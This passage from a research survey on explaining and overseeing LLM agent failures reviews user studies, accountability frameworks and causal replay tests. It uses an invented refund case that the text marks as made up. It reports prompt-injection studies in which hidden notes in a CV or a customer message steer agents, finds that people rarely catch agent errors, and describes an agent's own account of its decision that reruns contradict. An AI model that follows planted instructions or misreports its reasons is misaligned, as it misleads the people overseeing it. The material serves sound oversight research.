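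CHIVE includes the measured effects but mostly examines single answers. Part of its data comes from simulated multi-turn conversations with invented tool results. The researchers cut these conversations off before each of the model's replies, which tests the model's next step in something like an agent run, but the run never continues to an outcome.

The amount of computation required is one likely reason for the gap. An investigation with 10 to 15 edits and 30 answers per edit needs 300 to 450 answers. If each answer required rerunning an agent that makes 50 model calls, the same investigation would need 15,000 to 22,500 calls.

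### Tests with users

An explanation that passes these tests may still be of little use to a developer, and the studies of usefulness so far are small. For *XAGEN*, Wang, Koh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 practitioners at one multinational company about debugging groups of agents. Seven were developers, and two were experts in other fields with little AI experience. The practitioners described logs that took a long time to learn to read, and agents that carried on after something had clearly gone wrong. One practitioner waited ten minutes to check each fix, and another didn't know how to divide the credit for a task among three agents.

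XAGEN, the tool built from these interviews, turns a log into a flowchart, lets users comment on outputs, and has a language model judge whether each task met its goal. Eight people tried it on two deliberately flawed workflows, for webpage design and academic writing. For comparison, they also used raw logs and AgentOps, a commercial monitoring tool. They rated XAGEN higher for understanding, usability, helpfulness and satisfaction, and liked the flowchart best.

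These are all opinions. The study didn't measure how quickly people found errors or whether their corrections were right, and the researchers plan to add such measures. Some participants copied the judge's reasoning into their revised prompts, which would save time if the reasoning was right but would otherwise carry the judge's mistakes into the prompts.

Joshi (2026), in *XAI for Coding Agent Failures*, did measure performance. Ten technical and ten non-technical participants each saw three failures from a GPT-4 coding agent, which had failed in 32 of 87 runs. They saw one failure as a raw trace, one as a trace with an explanation from a chatbot of their choice, and one through Joshi's system, which classifies the failure and produces a diagram, a written explanation and recommended fixes. In each cell of the table, the technical group's average comes first.

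| Measure | Raw trace | Trace and chatbot explanation | Joshi's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes to understand the failure | 8.4 / 12.8 | 5.2 / 7.1 | 3.0 / 4.2 |
| Accuracy in naming the root cause | 42% / 18% | 68% / 52% | 89% / 76% |
| Quality of proposed fix, from 1 to 5 | 2.6 / 1.4 | 3.4 / 2.8 | 4.3 / 3.8 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 7 | 3.2 / 2.1 | 4.8 / 4.2 | 6.1 / 5.6 |

The comparison with a chatbot is valuable because many developers would otherwise use one. The differences are large but hard to interpret, because the paper doesn't explain who decided the correct root cause or how participants earned partial credit. If the answers followed the same categories as the system's explanations, participants could score well by repeating what they had read. The scores for proposed fixes have a similar problem, since participants could repeat the fixes the system recommended.

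The paper is also inconsistent in places. One passage attributes 43.8% of failures to planning, but a table lists only one planning failure out of 32. The abstract's claim that participants proposed correct fixes with 73% higher accuracy doesn't match the reported scores.

The system misclassified six of the 32 failures. Joshi doesn't report how participants did when they received a wrong classification. Those cases would be a harder test of the explanations, because a useful explanation should let people notice when it is wrong.

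### Confidence without accuracy

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied whether people can find errors in a web-browsing agent's trace. They ran three studies with 12 participants each. One task in the first study was to work out whether a family would save money with annual aquarium passes. Ten of 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find a child's price and estimated it, and only half of those participants noticed.

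The second study compared three summaries of finished runs. Participants recognised wrong answers as wrong 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a cited summary, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. These differences are uncertain because each design came with different questions and the percentages represent only 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23. The participants' written responses are more informative, and those who accepted wrong answers often wrote that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart can make a process look sensible while leaving out the step where the agent misread a page.

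The third study tested a new interface based on the checklist. Participants found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster, but their accuracy barely changed. When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident in the agent's answer than with the old interface. If the study had measured only speed and confidence, the new interface would have looked like a success.

People also seem to read traces selectively. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe interviews in which 17 developers said they spot-checked their agents' work instead of reviewing all of it. They also describe a study of four software engineers whose attention declined as a task went on. Neither account gives the share of a long trace that people read, which would be useful to know before designing an explanation that depends on how much they read.

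*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger experiment, in which 303 people worked with agents that an attacker had compromised. For instance, a hidden note in a CV might change an agent's ranking of job candidates. Beforehand, about three-quarters of participants said they often checked AI output, and a similar share felt confident they could spot problems. When participants saw only a general disclaimer at the start, 8.6% noticed anything wrong and 2.7% correctly identified the problem. Participants with high confidence did no better than those with low confidence. One participant admitted to checking only the first few results and trusting the rest.

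A warning that interrupted the task raised the share of people who noticed something to 25%. The paper gives two different sets of group sizes, so the exact effect of the warnings is uncertain. Many people who still missed the attack reported trusting agents more afterwards, and some took the warnings as a sign that the system was looking after them. Explanations might reassure people in the same way, even those who don't read them closely enough to find a mistake.

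## What a framework for the whole workflow would need

Several research groups have proposed ways to combine explanations of an agent's parts into an account of the whole run. Most of these proposals organise evidence well but do little to establish causes, and researchers have tried only some of them on real runs.

### Existing proposals

Raza and colleagues organise the subject around five questions, with a set of categories for each.

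| Question | Categories |
|---|---|
| What should people be able to see? | Goals, beliefs, plans, memory, tool inputs and outputs, policies, outcomes |
| Why should they see it? | Faithfulness, usefulness, compliance, robustness, equity, auditability |
| How can developers make it visible? | Built-in reasoning traces, explanations after the fact, study of the model's internals, logs and replay, dialogue with users |
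| When? | Before deployment, during a run, after a decision |
| For whom? | End users, developers, auditors, regulators, affected third parties |

They recommend making anything that can influence an agent's later behaviour observable to the people who need it. This would be a useful checklist for the shop because it would prompt someone to log the memory search. But the taxonomy lists beliefs alongside tool calls, even though software can record tool calls directly and people can only infer an LLM agent's beliefs.

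Raza and colleagues also propose a Minimal Explanation Packet, a standard record for each decision. It contains a summary of the plan and any rejected alternatives, references to the evidence, the tool calls and their results, the rules the decision triggered, signatures with timestamps, and an estimate of the energy and computation used. Before releasing a decision, software would check that the signatures are valid, the packet matches the trace, the plan and the trace agree closely enough, and any measured disparity between groups of people is below a set limit. If a check failed, the software would alert a person and roll back the decision.

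These checks would not reliably stop the refund, because an unaltered packet would pass them all if the agent had planned to refund the customer. The check on plans could also block good work, since the coding agents described earlier abandoned more than a quarter of their planned steps with no sign of harm. The packet is also vague about memory, since one table calls for a record of memory access but the list of contents and the worked example have no separate entry for it. Raza and colleagues did not test the packet.

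*From Features to Actions*, which shares several authors with that survey, reduces the packet to three parts: an explanation, the evidence linked to it, and signs of its reliability, such as violated criteria or the results of replays. The researchers used this version to organise their analysis of the airline and web runs described earlier. The signs of reliability there were a judge's labels, and the study reports no replays of the agents. It also didn't test whether a packet helped anyone find a fault.

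*Interpreting Agentic Systems* proposes accountability for the system as a whole. It proposes open-source tools that trace causes across many steps and distinguish between runs that overlap in time. Its proposals also include having experts evaluate explanations through realistic oversight tasks and having regulators cover sequences of decisions as well as single components. The paper argues for judging explanations by whether they help people predict, prevent and diagnose failures, rather than by how accurately they represent a model's internals. Usefulness matters, but if it were the only measure, the false explanation in the previous section would count as a success because it led nine out of ten managers to a working repair.

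The TAXAL framework, from *Triadic Fusion of Cognitive, Functional, and Causal Dimensions for Explainable LLMs*, is mainly a guide to fitting explanations to readers. A designer identifies the reader's role and decides whether that reader most needs understanding (the cognitive dimension), practical help (functional) or a faithful account of causes (causal). The designer then picks a method, weighs the trade-offs and revises the explanation after feedback. The paper's examples are scenarios, such as a contract-review assistant and a medical diagnosis, not recorded agent runs. Its ratings of methods are only illustrative, and some seem generous. The paper rates SHAP and LIME "high" on the causal dimension, although another table describes them as approximations.

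Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) ran a more thorough trial in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, on 548 traces of question-answering agents. Their software breaks the user's request into requirements. At each step, it marks whether the agent's next action treats a requirement as met, and whether the trace contains evidence that it is met, either in the agent's own text or in a tool's output. Every positive mark must point to a specific item in the trace. Comparing the marks reveals mismatches, such as when an agent treats a requirement as met without evidence. A language model then turns the results into prose.

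In the refund case, one requirement would be to find out when the parcel will arrive. The carrier's report contains the answer, but the agent doesn't use it in its next action, so the software should flag the evidence as missed. Flagging the refund itself would be harder, because the version in the trial took its requirements from the user's request, which didn't include a refund.

To check the software, a person reconstructed 32 of the runs by hand using the same categories. The software's reports matched 82% of these entries on average, compared with 6% when the same language model filled in the whole report at once. The gap is partly due to strict scoring, which counted an entry as wrong if any detail was wrong, and to the use of a low-cost model. The comparison measures only how faithful the reports are to the trace. The software runs no causal tests, so its reports can be accurate about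 what the agent read and did but still miss why it acted as it did.

### Eight requirements

None of these proposals would fully explain the refund. An adequate framework would have to meet eight requirements, each addressing a different question.

| Requirement | Question it answers | How mature the means are |
|---|---|---|
| A record that someone can reconstruct | What did the agent read and do? | Good for text and tool calls, weaker for outside systems |
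| An account of memory changes | Where did the information come from, and what disappeared? | Logging is practical, but few systems trace old conversations to new actions |
| Links from evidence to action | What material did the action draw on? | Good enough to narrow a search, but not to settle the cause |
| The alternatives considered | Why this action rather than another? | Good when software chooses by fixed rules, poor when the model chooses |
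| The contributions of harness and environment | Would the same request have had the same result elsewhere? | Rules and permissions are easy to log, but contributions are hard to measure |
| At least one causal test | Does changing the suspected cause change the action? | Workable for single steps, expensive for whole runs |
| Stated uncertainty | How sure is the answer, and what remains untested? | The statistics are well established, but many tools don't report them |
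| Versions for different readers | What does this reader need to know? | Easy to write, but there is little evidence that they help |

A framework needs a way to detect events missing from the trace. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent's log that contains three emails when an independent gateway recorded four. Checking each log entry against the gateway's record confirms that the email was sent, and checking each email in the gateway's record against the log reveals any the log left out. The shop could compare its refund log with its bank statement in the same way.

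An account of memory has to cover the agent's running record of its own work as well as its stored memories. *Claim Laundering* (2026) tested models on cases where this record disagreed with what the agent could observe. In all 12 combinations of model and task area, the record affected the model's decision more, on average, than the observation did. When a small model summarised failed steps, it wrote a misleading record in 39% of test cases, and these records made agents stop too early 46 to 53 percentage points more often. A developer who didn't check which component wrote the record might blame the deciding model for stopping and try to fix the wrong component.

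The alternatives are hard to document because a model may never write them down. *Brain API* (2026) describes software that chooses among declared capabilities under a set of policies, and records what it rejected and why. Its records contained the answers to all six audit questions, compared with two for an ordinary log of accepted and rejected requests. The questions came from the paper itself, so the score mainly shows that such records are possible. The records also cover only the software's choices, not the model's. Rerunning the same step many times and counting what the model does gives a rough list of its likely alternatives.

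To show what the harness contributed, *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes one sealed record per decision. It names the policy clauses behind the decision and everyone in the chain of delegation, and reports whether each control did what it was supposed to do. Measuring how much each party contributed is harder. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, define the contribution of party p to a harm ω in trajectory τ as

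κ(p, ω, τ) = Pr(ω | τ) − Pr(ω | τ₋ₚ),

where τ₋ₚ is the same run with p's relevant decisions neutralised. They assign responsibility in proportion to κ for harms that a party could have foreseen, and leave any remainder to institutions such as standards bodies. Suppose the company that supplies the memory tool and the shop that wrote the instructions each did enough to cause the refund alone. Removing either one's decisions changes nothing, so κ is zero for both and all the responsibility falls on institutions. Their paper is mainly a position paper with preliminary experiments, and it describes κ as a theoretical anchor rather than something one can observe directly.

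Causal tests have progressed further. *Causal Agent Replay* resamples each step many times from the same model and lets the run continue. Resampling an early, irrelevant step can change the outcome because the decisive step is resampled too, so the method picks the latest step where resampling still makes a clear difference. In its refund example, where a customer's message contained a hidden instruction to pay, the method picked the agent's decision to refund rather than the payment call that carried it out. Its formal tests used artificial runs with known causes, and its demonstrations used simulated tools. On four benchmarks, including medical browsing, *CausalFlow* (2026) changed steps and reran the rest, which turned a substantial share of failed runs into successes.

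*DriftGuard* (2026) comes closest to the test the shop needs. It restarts two copies of a run from the same saved point, with the same tools and random seed, and neutralises one memory in one copy. It does this three times for each memory. Three pairs may be enough to label a large collection of examples, but they are too few to measure the size of an effect in a single case.

A framework should also state which claims each piece of evidence can support. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) does this by specifying the property, the mechanism and the scope. For instance, a signed approval is evidence that someone recorded an approval and that nobody altered it, but not that the approver read the case. *The Delegation Blind Spot* (2026) proposes a "decision receipt" that separates what the agent did, what the customer told it, what it inferred and what the customer later confirmed.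 In the refund case, "the customer is unhappy" would be recorded as an inference, since the customer had only asked for news. The receipt is a prototype, and the paper didn't measure whether it improves decisions.

Readers may also want different explanations at different times. *Less Interaction But More Explanation* (Jang and Sundar, 2026) suggests letting users choose when to see explanations of an agent's actions, its uncertainty and its coordination with others. *Agentic Business Process Management* (2026) notes that frequent changes can confuse people during long processes, and lists when to give a full explanation rather than just an update as an open problem.

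### A completed record for the refund

The following record meets all eight requirements. All the data are invented, and some come from earlier examples. Each causal test restarted the agent just before it wrote its reasoning and reran that step 20 times.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action and contrast | The agent refunded the full price of €30 at 10:04 instead of passing on the carrier's news. |
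| Record | The harness saved every model input, tool result, version and setting. The refund also appears on the bank statement. The carrier's internal records are unavailable. |
| Memory | The search returned entries 4417 and 2093, with similarity scores of 0.84 and 0.81. The limit of two excluded entry 3120, at 0.80, in which the agent passed on the carrier's news. The customer behind entry 4417 had asked for a refund, but the entry omits this. The shop has deleted the conversation behind entry 2093. No compaction took place. |
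| Evidence linked to the action | Gains in log probability: old cases 5.5, written reasoning 2.8, carrier's report 0.3. |
| Alternatives | The agent could have sent a message or passed the case to a person, but it mentioned neither option. In the unchanged reruns, it paid 18 times and sent a message twice. |
| Harness and environment | The harness pays refunds under €50 without approval. The carrier correctly reported a delay, with delivery due in two days. |
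| Causal tests | Refunds in 20 reruns: 18 with nothing changed, 5 with "no similar cases found", 6 with irrelevant records, 4 with the old cases but no delay in the carrier's report, and 1 with neither. |
| Agent's account | Before paying: "The parcel is late, the customer is unhappy, and a refund would put things right." When asked later: "I refunded the order because the parcel was late. The earlier cases made no difference." |
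| Uncertainty | With a delay, the old cases raised the refund rate by 65 points (95% interval 35 to 81). With the old cases, the delay raised it by 70 points (40 to 84). The tests cover one customer's case and only the next action. Nobody has tested the two entries separately, and nobody knows why the model followed them. |
| Customer's version | "Our automated agent gave you a refund you had not asked for, because your parcel was late and it followed earlier cases. Your parcel should still arrive in two days." |
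| Developer's version | "When the carrier reported a delay, entries 4417 and 2093 together raised the refund rate from 25% to 90%. Entry 4417 should state that the customer had asked for a refund." |
| Auditor's version | "No person approved the refund. The €50 rule allowed it. Since May, the agent has issued 11 other unrequested refunds with these entries in its context." |

### When the agent's account conflicts with the tests

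The agent blamed the late parcel, but the attribution scores and the reruns both indicate that the old cases also influenced its decision. The reruns support only one of the two claims in the agent's later statement, that the delay mattered. The agent usually paid only when both the delay and the old cases were present, so attributing the payment to its memory alone would be as incomplete as the agent's own explanation.

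The attribution scores alone would have misled the shop about the delay. The carrier's report scored only 0.3, probably because the customer had already written that the parcel was late.

Such conflicts are not unusual. *TriEx* (2026) compared agents' explanations with their beliefs about other agents and with outside audits, in a controlled game, and found systematic failures of faithfulness. A framework therefore needs a fixed rule for reporting conflicts, so that people can't simply choose the account they prefer. It could work as follows:

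1. Quote the agent's statement, note when the agent wrote it, and split it into separate claims.
2. On what happened, give independent records and the harness's log priority over the statement.
3. On why it happened, give well-designed reruns of the same agent priority over attribution scores, and give both priority over the statement.
4. Mark each claim as supported, contradicted or untested, and never present a contradicted claim to any reader as the reason.
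5. If nobody has run a suitable causal test, report both accounts and describe the cause as unresolved.

For the refund, the report would lead with the combination of a late parcel and the old cases. It would mark the agent's first claim as supported but incomplete, and its second as contradicted.

One of the eight runs that Qian and colleagues studied shows why the last step matters. The agent had to identify a country through web searches. It repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it lacked evidence, but answered anyway. Attribution gave the highest score to an early search result containing the word "Belarusian". A report that quoted only the agent's statements about missing evidence would make it look careful. If the report gave only the score, readers could take an untested cause as established. Without a rerun to test that cause, the report should include both the statements and the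 score.

The agent's written reasoning may still have had an effect even when a claim is contradicted. In the file-lock experiment from *Computation, Not Memory*, models moved a locked file in nearly 40% of pairs when given reasoning written for an unlocked one. The shop could run a similar test by keeping the old cases and replacing only the reasoning.

### Cost, privacy and false assurance

The causal tests in the record took 100 reruns for one decision. If the shop's agent handles 1,000 conversations a day and makes four model calls in each, testing every call this way would add 400,000 calls a day to the 4,000 it already makes. Investigations also take people's time. METR spent six days at OpenAI on what it called a brief investigation of one incident, and The Decoder reports that a full one could take weeks or months.

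Privacy is a problem because explaining one customer's refund requires the shop to keep and examine other customers' conversations. Raza and colleagues recommend selective disclosure, which gives each reader only what their role requires. The five-plane architecture also lets software redact fields that a policy forbids storing in plain text. Reruns need the original text, so the shop could run its tests soon after a suspicious action, keep the results and delete the personal details. This wouldn't help with a complaint that arrived after the deletion.

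A neat explanation can also look more reliable than it is. When Vineis and colleagues had a language model summarise traces directly, people rated 73% of the summaries positively for covering the essentials, but 46% received the lowest rating for faithfulness to the trace. An automated judge caught only 3 of the 18 summaries that people had rated as poor overall, so a shop that used it to approve explanations would have approved most of the bad ones. The shop would do better to check a sample of explanations with reruns and to show readers which claims nobody has tested.

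### Limits and explanations

To prevent a known kind of harm, the shop should spend its money on testing and limiting the agent rather than explaining it. An approval rule for unrequested refunds, for example, is cheap and works even against causes that nobody has found. The shop shouldn't wait for an explanation before adding such an obvious limit.

However, the same past cases might also lead the agent to send free replacements, which a limit on refunds wouldn't stop. If the shop knew that entry 4417 had lost an important fact, it would examine how it writes memories, which could prevent other mistakes. Testing can reveal that an agent gives too many refunds, but someone still has to find out why before fixing the cause. A person who wants to contest a decision also can't learn the reasons for it from a limit.

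An experiment could help decide how to divide the budget. One team could spend its whole budget on tests and limits, while another with an equal budget spent part of it on explanations. Counting the later failures under each approach, including new kinds, would apply the standard that *Interpreting Agentic Systems* proposes.

### Full explanations for consequential actions

Most of the cost comes from causal tests, so the shop could save them for the actions that matter most.

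| Actions | What the shop produces |
|---|---|
| All actions | A basic record and a point from which the step can restart |
| Payments, deletions, messages to outsiders and decisions about people's rights | Links to the evidence, the rule that allowed the action, and a check against the user's request |
| Harmful, disputed or puzzling actions, plus a random sample of the rest | Causal tests and a full explanation record |

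The harness should categorize each action, because an agent that misunderstands its task may also misjudge which of its actions are important. If the shop fully investigated five suspicious actions and five random ones each day, it would add 1,000 model calls, an increase of 25%, instead of 400,000.

The random sample could reveal problems that the categories miss, but only fairly common ones. If a hidden cause affects 1% of ordinary actions, a month's sample of 150 has about a 78% chance of including at least one affected action. If it affects 0.1%, the chance is only 14%.

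The shop still needs a basic record of every action, because some actions become important only later. Entry 4417 was a short note about a satisfied customer, and nobody would have classed it as consequential when the agent wrote it.
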